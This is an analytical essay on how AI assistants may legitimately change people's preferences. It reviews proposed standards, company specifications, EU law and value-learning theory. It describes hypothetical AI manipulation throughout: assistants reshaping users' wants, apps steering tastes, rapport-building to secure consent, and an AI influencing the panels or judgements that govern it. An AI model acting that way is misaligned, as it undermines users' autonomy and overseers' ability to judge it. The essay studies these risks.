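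Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions on how an AI may change a person, instead of a single criterion. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values.

| Condition | What it requires | What designers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers do not conflict too much | A measure of conflict and a limit |
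| Reflective endorsement | The person is not too dissatisfied when looking back | The time of looking back, and what could have gone differently |
| Bounded influence | Preferences do not move too far or too fast from a baseline | A baseline, a measure of distance and two limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the beliefs behind preferences do not grow, on average | A standard of evidence and a list of relevant beliefs |
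| Empowerment | When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it favours keeping their options open | A way to measure options |

Designers could express every row in mathematics, without words such as "good" or "legitimate", but some of the resulting formulas allow what they are supposed to prevent.

Coherence is an example. Suppose Alice's short-term wants would lead her to order fast food nine times out of ten, while her values would lead her to do so one time in ten. If we measure conflict by the gap between these probabilities, it is 0.8. Her assistant could remove the conflict by helping her cravings fade until both figures are 0.1. It could also soothe her worries about health until both are 0.9, as the assistant in the second version of her story did. Both outcomes score equally well on a measure that treats the layers symmetrically. Kanwal and Tran want systems to bring practical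 choices into line with people's broader commitments, and most people would probably agree. But that is a judgement about which part of Alice has authority, which the formula does not include.

The limit on influence uses the distance

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy and $d$ measures how far apart two preference states are. The distances must add up to no more than a fixed budget, and no single one may be too large. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss drastic changes. Suppose someone's support for a policy is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an AI is equally likely to push it to 0 or to 100. The average is still 50, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing whole probability distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would fix this.

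A better formula would still need a baseline. Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on culture and setting, and that designers might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's current path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. Hassan would therefore qualify for an exception, and someone would have to decide which other people qualify.

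Reflective endorsement has a similar gap, because whether a person endorses a change can depend on when they look back. Hassan might approve of the block at breakfast and resent it at ten in the evening. Kanwal and Tran say that deciding how to measure endorsement involves substantive normative commitments.

Epistemic integrity comes closest to a standard without moral terms. It covers only factual errors, and it applies to what a person ends up believing rather than to each statement. It can therefore be used to detect an AI that misleads people with carefully chosen truths, provided there is good evidence about the conclusion. Taken literally, it would rule out a lesson that corrected nine of a student's beliefs but slightly worsened a tenth, so designers would have to decide which errors to tolerate. It also doesn't cover influence that works without changing beliefs, such as frightening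 Charlie with facts he already knows.

Kanwal and Tran give no explicit limit for empowerment. Other researchers usually measure it by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next, but this measure does not show which possibilities are worth keeping. Someone who has a child or joins a monastery gives up many options and may be right to do so.

Kanwal and Tran present their conditions as normative choices that designers can now see and debate, not as the only correct ones. This is better than leaving such choices implicit in a system's design. Letting each user set the limits would still require those choices, since an AI could also change what limits the user wants.

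### Whether choices reveal why someone changed

To apply any of these standards, developers need to know how a preference changed. They may not be able to learn this from a record of choices, even one that covers several weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a study in which participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

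Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 who had also completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Nobody was trying to persuade them, so a developer looking for an AI's influence has to distinguish it from this ordinary variation. If someone would answer differently one time in five anyway, a single changed answer is weak evidence that an AI changed their mind.

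The changes were not purely random. They were more common when a participant found the comparison hard, took more features into account or spent longer on the answer. To see whether people's ways of deciding had changed too, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and checked how well the models agreed. They then split the participants at the median on both measures:

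| | Models agreed more | Models agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed less | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers changed more | 55 people | 153 people |

People in the top row relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and trying to save effort, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. The data fit both explanations, but an AI would have a better reason to follow the later choices if the second were true.

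The instability also made the participants harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher, on average, for the 153 people in the bottom right cell than for the 147 in the top left.

These groups do not show how many people really changed their minds. A median split puts about half of the participants on the unstable side of each measure whatever they do, and a model fitted to only 60 choices can shift by chance. But even with better measurements, the changes would still need explaining. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. This could help distinguish a tired participant from a thoughtful one, but it works less well after persuasion, because Convinced Bob can give reasons too, and he may have got them from the AI.

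### Testing the standards on familiar influences

Ammann suggests testing her account on cases such as parenting and education. The table applies four of the standards to five familiar kinds of influence, giving rough judgements about typical cases.

| Influence | Can the person steer or stop it? | Is the change small? | Do beliefs stay at least as accurate? | Do options stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
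| Compulsory schooling | No | No | Usually | Usually |
| Therapy that the patient sought | Yes | Often not | Usually | Usually |
| One perfume advertisement | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religious conversion after long study | Yes | No | Disputed | Depends on the religion |
| A truthful but relentless persuader | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

If self-determination and small changes were strict requirements, compulsory schooling would do worse than advertising. Defenders of schooling can answer that young children cannot yet direct their own development and that school helps them do so later. They can also compare a school with other schools instead of with no school. Both answers assume that it is good for a child to become an adult who can choose among many ways of life, but a community that wants its children to continue their parents' way of life may disagree.

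Therapy fits the idea of self-determination better, but patients don't always choose where it leads. Someone who seeks help with grief may finish wanting to end their marriage. Most people would accept this if the patient could have stopped at any session, which suggests that consent to a process can be enough even when nobody foresaw the result.

A single perfume advertisement passes easily because it changes little and may make no factual claim. Thousands of advertisements can greatly change what Farah wants, so a limit on total influence matters more here than a limit on each step. But critics often object to advertising because it exploits envy or insecurity, which none of the four columns measures.

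A standard based on self-determination works best in cases of religious conversion. Suppose Miriam converts after a year of reading, prayer and arguments with friends. Her sister converts to the same religion after a week at a retreat where the organisers kept her short of sleep and took away her phone. We can condemn what happened to the sister without deciding whether the religion is true. A standard based on accuracy cannot distinguish the two women, because they now hold the same beliefs. Believers and atheists would also disagree about whether those beliefs are errors.

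Relentless persuasion reveals a different weakness. Diana's trainer might never lie, exaggerate or flatter, and might answer all her objections with sound evidence, but raise the subject every time she picks up her phone until she gives in. Her beliefs about exercise would then be more accurate, so someone who cares only about accuracy would find nothing wrong. Someone who cares about self-determination might still say that the trainer wore her down.

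A right to tell an assistant to drop a subject would protect Diana, but it brings self-determination into conflict with epistemic integrity in Erin's case. Erin has told her assistant never to mention insulin because she thinks it is poison. Self-determination seems to require the assistant to stay silent, but epistemic integrity would let it speak, since Kanwal and Tran allow an AI to correct factual errors where there is reliable evidence. A defender of self-determination could reply that the assistant should speak because nobody can direct their own life on the basis of a deadly mistake. This is persuasive for Erin, but it makes accuracy part of self-determination, and the relentless trainer could use a milder version of the argument against Diana.

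Requiring a change to pass every standard would leave Erin in danger and rule out most schools. Accepting any change that passes one standard would let the relentless trainer continue. Designers who want something in between have to decide which standard takes priority when two conflict.

### What companies and lawmakers have chosen

Developers and lawmakers have already had to make such decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, including evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". "Illegitimate" is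 a moral term, but the document's examples give it some content by excluding bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. The document also forbids deceiving people through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

They instead judge reliance on the assistant by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Because this test concerns what people would endorse, it does not depend entirely on the answers of a user the AI may already have changed. But Claude has to estimate what the user would conclude, and its training affects that estimate.

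Askell and colleagues also go beyond standards for how preferences change. They want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to draw on accumulated human wisdom about what it means to be good for someone. They consider flattery and encouraging isolation corrosive, and supporting a person's growth a form of care. They don't treat inaction as a safe default, because they think an unhelpful answer has downsides of its own. Their approach therefore combines a standard of rational influence with a partial view of what is good for people. They describe what Anthropic intends and acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may differ.

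OpenAI puts more weight on who gives the instructions. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. It cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons.

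OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, said that models should avoid steering users with an agenda, and should try to understand users' goals and give critical feedback where appropriate. An earlier version also told models not to help with targeted manipulation of political views, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The main standard here is that users should make their own decisions. This limits how far OpenAI can impose its opinions, but ranking OpenAI, developers and users does not by itself settle whether Alice's earlier instruction outranks her later one.

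European law adds a test of harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In its 2025 guidelines on the Act, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

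The ban thus depends on the method used, what people would otherwise have decided, and whether the harm is serious enough. An AI that deceived Bob into a harmless false belief would probably fall outside the ban, although it would violate Anthropic's standard. Diana's truthful trainer would probably be lawful too. The harm threshold suits a law backed by large fines, since legislators may want to punish only serious cases, but it means that officials must judge both the method and which outcomes are bad for people.

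### Whether people with different ideals can accept the same standard

Both companies and the European Union give autonomy a central place. A commentary in Lawfare objects that Anthropic's constitution reflects the ethics of a Western, educated and rich culture, because it treats the autonomous, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern. If that is right, standards for how preferences change promote one ideal of the good life rather than a compromise between several.

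The objection is a fair criticism of some rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage independent thinking and offer balanced perspectives where relevant. Suppose Yusuf believes that a good life means accepting his religious tradition and that constant questioning would make him a worse person. An assistant that kept encouraging him to reach his own conclusions would be changing him in a direction he rejects. A defender could say that Yusuf may still choose his tradition after considering the alternatives, but Yusuf does not think he should treat his faith as one option among several.

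Other rules are easier to agree on. Yusuf and an atheist both have reason to oppose AI systems that convert people by lying to them or exploiting their loneliness, since neither knows whose systems will be most persuasive. Ammann makes a similar argument from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, that people designing a society without knowing their own position in it would want everyone to be free to develop their values. She also cites John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what matters, so their ability to change their minds should be protected. Askell and colleagues give another reason, which does not depend on an ideal of independence. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

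These arguments support less than the full ideal of self-determination. If Yusuf is certain that his religion is true, he may see no benefit in protecting people's ability to leave it, and he could prefer a society that makes leaving difficult even if he didn't know what his place in it would be. But he would not want a company's chatbot to deceive him. He and the atheist can agree to forbid methods such as lying, threatening and exploiting weakness without agreeing that a life people choose for themselves is better than one they inherit.

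Forbidding those methods is still a substantive moral choice, but people with very different ideals can agree on it without ranking anyone's preferences. The ban helps in Bob's case if the AI would have to mislead him to convince him.

Judging how a preference changed does not help when nobody has used a forbidden method. Diana gets tired and recovers every day without anyone deceiving or pressuring her, so neither of her preferences has a suspect history, but her trainer still has to decide whether to nudge her. Designers could add a rule that the AI should serve whatever the person wants now, as long as that preference came about acceptably. The trainer would then leave Diana on the couch. But in the first version of Alice's story, where her assistant has no part in her change of heart, the assistant would have to order the fast food she had asked it to refuse. To avoid this, designers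 would have to give Alice's earlier request more authority than her later one, and the way her preferences changed gives them no reason to.

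## Whether value learning can be morally neutral

Designers who do not want to rank Alice's two requests might hope that more evidence about Alice will settle the matter. Value learning relies on this hope. An AI infers what people want from what they do and say, then acts on what it has inferred. Because the values come from those people and the designers supply only a method of inference, ideally nobody at the company has to take a moral position.

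### Learning values instead of installing them

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known version of this picture in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. When critics asked whose values he planned to put into machines, he answered that "putting in values" is the mistake he wants to avoid, because they are so hard to get exactly right and an error could be catastrophic (quoted in Gardels, *Human-Compatible AI*). Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain. In principle there could be a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

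Russell sets out the method in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the basic mathematical version, called an assistance game, a robot has to bring about the best outcome, but only the person knows how good each outcome is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities as it observes the person. Under certain assumptions, such a robot never has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

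Other researchers have claimed neutrality more directly. According to a survey of alignment papers by Smart and colleagues, Jan Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their approach to learning rewards was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" if people could supply enough feedback. Smart and colleagues also found that 82% of the papers they surveyed used preferences as a stand-in for values.

Morally neutral value learning is attractive because people want different things. A monk and a stockbroker could use the same assistant, which would learn that one wants silence and the other wants market news. Its engineers would not have to decide which of them lives better. For Carla, who wants a reminder whenever she misses a tablet, value learning could work almost exactly as its supporters hope.

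Russell does not claim that value learning removes every moral question. In his reply to Gardels, he says that someone has to make trade-offs when an action affects people with conflicting preferences, and that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing them. He also lists deciding on behalf of a person whose preferences change as an open philosophical problem.

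### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes several meanings of neutrality. A state has neutrality of aim if it never adopts a policy in order to make a particular way of life more or less successful. It has neutrality of effects if its policies, taken together, do not make some ways of life more successful than others, compared with a suitable baseline. A way of life can succeed by attracting more people or by becoming easier to follow.

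A policy can be neutral in its aim without being neutral in its effects. In an example adapted from Patten, a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The town favours neither sport, but only the softball players can find enough people for a game.

Patten points out that even basic liberties do not have neutral effects, because boring and unpopular ways of life lose followers when people are free to leave. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) applies the philosophical debate to AI developers and concludes that they can only approximate neutrality. Even doing nothing is not neutral. For example, staying out of an international conflict often helps the stronger country. A defender of value learning should therefore claim only neutrality of aim.

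Influence most directly threatens neutrality of effects. Suppose the designers of Farah's video app have no opinion about how she should live and train the app to satisfy whatever she wants. Videos can satisfy an interest in fashion more easily than a wish to learn the cello, so the app may strengthen her interest in fashion and weaken her wish to learn the cello. An influence incentive makes such effects systematic, because the app earns reward by moving every user towards tastes it can easily satisfy.

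The designers' aims can remain neutral until they notice what the app is doing. They then have to decide whether to correct it, and towards what. They can choose a baseline because it is simple to check and still favour no way of life, but if they choose it because they think music is a better use of Farah's time than fashion, they give up neutrality of aim too.

### One record of behaviour, two sets of values

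Value learning is difficult even when nobody's preferences change. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

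Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

A formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of human choice in alignment research gives a more lifelike example. It assumes that people usually choose what they value more, but sometimes slip. For Alice's choice between fast food and a salad, it becomes

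$$P(\text{fast food}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta D}}$$

where $D$ is how much more she values the fast food and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. If she orders fast food nine times out of ten, βD must be about 2.2. Two hypotheses fit equally well:

| Hypothesis | β | $D$ | Predicted share of fast-food orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice values fast food more and usually chooses what she values | 1 | +2.2 | 90% |
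| Alice values salad more and usually chooses what she does not value | −1 | −2.2 | 90% |

Under the first hypothesis her assistant should order the burger, and under the second it should order the salad. Researchers normally exclude the second hypothesis by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption, but Alice's orders do not establish that β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help choose between the two hypotheses, though scientists often use it to choose between theories that fit the data. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis. Turning the first hypothesis into the second takes only two minus signs, so the programs are almost equally long.

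They also argue that some of the simplest hypotheses are absurd. One is that Alice values nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she always does exactly what she wants most, so that none of her choices is ever a mistake. A realistic account has to state how strong each of her biases is in each situation, which makes it longer. (This last step is an informal argument, and the results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.)

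Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. They do not think this makes value learning hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions. A few of these, together with enough data, might be sufficient to infer what people value.

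Some of the assumptions require little moral judgment. Almost everyone can accept that people get what they value more often than chance would predict. But Alice's orders also fit a third hypothesis, that she values the salad 1 point more than the burger and hunger adds 3.2 points to the burger's appeal. This differs from the first hypothesis only in treating her hunger as interference with her values instead of as part of them. People who agreed on everything she does and feels could still disagree about which is right, and the answer determines what her assistant should order.

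Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would rule out the possibility that Alice reliably chooses what she does not value, and it would explain many errors as shortcuts. It also gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, which the researchers count as a moral advantage. Hassan decides carefully in the morning to stop betting and bets quickly at night, so the assumption gives more weight to his morning decision. Many people would agree with that result, but it depends partly on the researchers' view of which decisions deserve more weight.

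### From what people want to what an AI should do

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that even if designers overcame this difficulty and knew exactly what Alice wants, they would still not know what an AI ought to do. He relies on David Hume's observation that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. A choice might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to steer the AI. Spizzirri claims that the record of the choice looks the same in every case and that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity.

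This combines two problems. The first is whether Alice misunderstood the menu, a factual question that someone could investigate by explaining the menu and seeing whether she changes her order. The second is whether a whim should count for as much as a commitment. Hume's point applies to this second question because it isn't factual.

A defender of value learning can supply the missing premise that an AI ought to give people what they want. This is only one value judgement, and people with very different ideals could accept it. It determines what the AI should do for Carla but not for Bob, because he wants opposite things depending on what the AI does. The defender has to add "what they want now" or "what they wanted before the AI arrived", and either addition is a further premise that does not follow from the facts. Hume's argument shows that designers need at least one value judgement,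 and Bob's case shows that they need more than this one.

Spizzirri thinks that any fixed description of human values will become outdated as AI changes the world, so he recommends systems whose values keep developing through contact with people. But an AI can almost certainly steer any process that people can revise while it runs, as Armstrong and colleagues warned. In one of Spizzirri's own examples, an assistant that must obtain consent may build so much emotional rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. If the AI's values also developed through such relationships, its users' approval would be poor evidence that the values had developed well.

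### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Alice might prefer salad to burgers because she cares about her health or because she is tired of burgers. If a restaurant introduces a healthy burger, her assistant needs to know the reason to decide whether to suggest it. Standard decision theory describes how to satisfy preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

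Sometimes a person may have no complete ranking of options for an AI to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. A model that assigns a single number to each option would hide this uncertainty, and an assistant that acted on those numbers would settle a question the person had left open.

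*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preference data mix values with addictions, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Researchers have tried to clean the data, for instance by asking what people would want with full information or by leaving out choices made during addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorted choice, and preferences do not settle either question.

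They make a similar point about asking people directly. A researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and choosing a few requires some idea of what values are. To find out whether someone values integrity, the researcher might ask about telling the truth when it would be unkind, which presupposes an understanding of integrity. Choosing questions seems a smaller departure from neutrality than cleaning the data, because the choice of question need not determine the answer. For example, a questionnaire about integrity can show that the respondent cares little for it. But if no question covers a value, the researcher may never find it in the data.

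Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people care about things and distinguish values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. The models would also distinguish a change in values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation. The researchers say the models need not impose a single vision of a good life, and compare them to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say.

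A grammar of values determines what an AI can count as a value, so it can exclude things a person cares about. Suppose a man plays poker every night and says that risk makes life worth living. If the AI classifies this as a value, it finds him a game, but if it classifies it as an addiction, it suggests something else. His life may go differently depending on where the designers drew the line. Richer data would help the AI understand him, but the designers would still need a standard for deciding which of his desires count as values.

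### A learner that affects its own evidence

An assistant that is learning what Bob wants may change what he wants in the process. If it leaves him alone for a month, his behaviour will show that he dislikes conspiracy theories, but if it shows them to him, his later behaviour will show that he likes them. Both records would be accurate, yet even a perfect statistician would draw opposite conclusions from them, and the assistant's conduct partly determines which one it has to learn from.

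Armstrong and colleagues say that when the child can get either career goal by choosing which parent to ask, this is "not really a 'learning' process at all". The difficulty also goes beyond the one described by Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even if the assistant knew everything about both Bobs, including their values and biases, it still would not know which of them to bring about.

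An AI assistant can shape a person's preferences without any bad intention. It might guess that Farah probably likes jazz slightly more than folk music and play her jazz for a month. If people grow fond of what they hear, she ends up liking jazz, and the guess looks correct. If the assistant had guessed folk and played her that instead, that guess would have looked equally correct. An uninfluenceable learning process would remove any reward for choosing convenient evidence, but its designers have to specify in advance which evidence determines her values.

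The same problem affects attempts to detect manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose very badly by their own values. To apply this test, someone must first separate people's values from their errors. If we assume that Alice always does exactly what she wants most, then by this test no assistant could manipulate her.

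*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It studies an AI that observes someone who is bad at this at first and improves with experience. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Its model assumes that the person has a single underlying reward function and gradually learns to pursue it. The model could correctly identify that Diana had always liked being active and needed time to discover it, but it could also treat Bob's conversion as progress towards what he had wanted all along. Before designers can rely on the model, they have to decide whether a person has learned something or has come to want something different, and behaviour alone may fit both descriptions.

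### Handing the choice to users or the public

Designers could accept that someone must make these choices but leave them to each user, who could set rules in advance, such as "follow what I tell you in the morning". The designers would then not have to judge whether Hassan should bet, and they would respect his right to run his own life. But they would still have to decide when he may set the rule and whether he may cancel it at ten in the evening.

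A public process avoids part of this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in each role. Suppose a panel of citizens decides what a news assistant may do for people like Bob. Its members can consider both versions of Bob from the outside, and they can decide before the assistant has influenced anyone. People who disagree with the result may also accept it more readily than a decision by a company's engineers.

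Delegating the decision to a panel removes the designers' private judgement about Bob. The panel then makes the moral choice, but someone must still choose its members, the question it answers and the limits on what it may approve. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that alignment requires more than making a model agree with an average rater, because it needs a procedure for evaluating preferences and distinguishing legitimate differences from preventable harm. A panel that simply counted votes would not meet this requirement. Later panels may also consist of people who use the assistant every day, so the AI could influence the standard that governs it.

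The designers' reason for delegating is also a moral position, but their neutrality can still be real. Patten defends state neutrality because he thinks people should have a fair opportunity to pursue their own idea of a good life. He acknowledges that this value is not neutral, and he does not extend neutrality to ways of life that would deny others the same opportunity. Designers could likewise decline to favour any way of life because they believe people are entitled to choose their own. They would be neutral between the monk and the stockbroker, but not towards someone who wanted to use an assistant to control other people.

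### Staying uncertain

An AI could also avoid committing to one standard by giving some probability to the view that Bob's initial preferences should count and some to the view that his later ones should. This uncertainty has practical advantages. According to Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a robot that is uncertain what people want will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know, and will defer to human control. An assistant unsure which of Bob's preferences should count might similarly ask before doing anything hard to undo.

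When the assistant has to act, however, its probabilities function as a moral judgement. In the three-step version of Bob's case, it should leave him alone only if it is more than about 65% confident that his initial preferences are the right standard. At even odds, it should convince him. These probabilities have exactly the same effect as fixed weights on the two Bobs, and they also require ratings on a shared scale.

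Russell points out that uncertainty about objectives that no further evidence can resolve is mathematically equivalent to a definite objective that averages the possibilities. Uncertainty changes an AI's behaviour in a deeper way only when the AI can learn more. It can learn more about what Bob will click, but that does not tell it which version of Bob has authority. If it asked him, he would answer according to the state he was in. Uncertainty therefore removes the need to choose a single standard outright, but setting the starting probabilities and deciding what the AI may count as evidence about them still require moral choices.

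### Learning the standard from people

If people can judge which influences are acceptable, perhaps an AI can learn those judgements. Developers could show thousands of people descriptions like those of Bob, Diana and Erin, ask whether the AI acted properly, and train a model to predict the answers for new cases. Nobody would have to define manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that language models seem to have learned a good deal about how people use evaluative words, which makes this approach more realistic than it once was.

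The proposal works best where people agree. Suppose 97% of those asked object to lying to Bob, and 52% approve of nudging Diana. Developers can follow the first answer without worrying much about how they collected it. The second could change if they asked different people, and following it would let a bare majority decide how Diana's trainer treats her. Gabriel asks whose behaviour to learn from, and the same question applies here to moral judgements.

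The judgements are also not fully stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that people within one culture disagree about what is rational, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. To learn a standard from these judgements, developers would first need another standard for deciding which variations are errors.

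Designers would also have to protect people's judgements about acceptable influence from the AI's own influence. If they collect the judgements once, before release, the AI cannot change them, but people who later change their minds cannot revise them either. If they keep collecting them, a popular assistant may gradually persuade the public that its own methods are acceptable. Designers who have the AI learn the standard do not need to state it themselves, but they still have to choose whose judgements to use, when to collect them and what to do when the judges disagree.

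### If a person's good is a matter of fact

The most ambitious reply is that designers have no moral choice to make. If some lives really are better for a person than others, designers can investigate which they are, as doctors investigate which diets are healthy. Perfectionists hold a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, they think the standard of a good life is objective and should guide people even towards things they do not desire. Some also believe that many different lives are equally worthy, so a designer who agreed could remain neutral among those lives and still rule out others.

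A less controversial version concerns what people want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that much of value learning consists of inferring some values from others. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer that he would not want one there. People want many things because they expect them to lead to something else they want. An AI that learns these connections can predict preferences that no behaviour has revealed, including those about catastrophes that have never happened.

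His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference it makes, in the person's own view, to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. Suppose Carla rates having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes that a vaccination would lower her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 points to her, even if she has no feelings about vaccination itself.

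This approach could settle some conflicts that look like clashes of values but rest on different beliefs. The case of the two Bobs may be one, if both want the conspiracy material only when it is true. Erin's refusal of insulin may be another, since she wants to live and thinks insulin is poison.

But de Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and does not claim that an AI should promote what people want. He ends with a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. Inference can reveal both what the smoker wants and what they would want if they knew the risks, but designers still have to decide which to serve. Inference also cannot go beyond what people value for its own sake, which for Diana may be rest when she is tired and vigour when she is energised.

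Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. If it is true, one of the Dianas might be wrong about which life is better. Spizzirri accepts that alignment would then be a problem of estimation instead of specification. He objects that realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and that nobody knows how to check whether a machine has found them. The objection is serious but does not refute realism, since scientists also disagreed about many facts before they had good ways to test them.

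If moral realism is true, designers who side with energised Diana could be right, so their choice need not be arbitrary. If they are right, people who knew all the facts, including the moral ones, would agree with them. The choice would then be technical, in the sense that agreement on the facts settles it. But the designers would still be judging that one of Diana's preferences is better than the other, because that is the moral fact they claim to have found.
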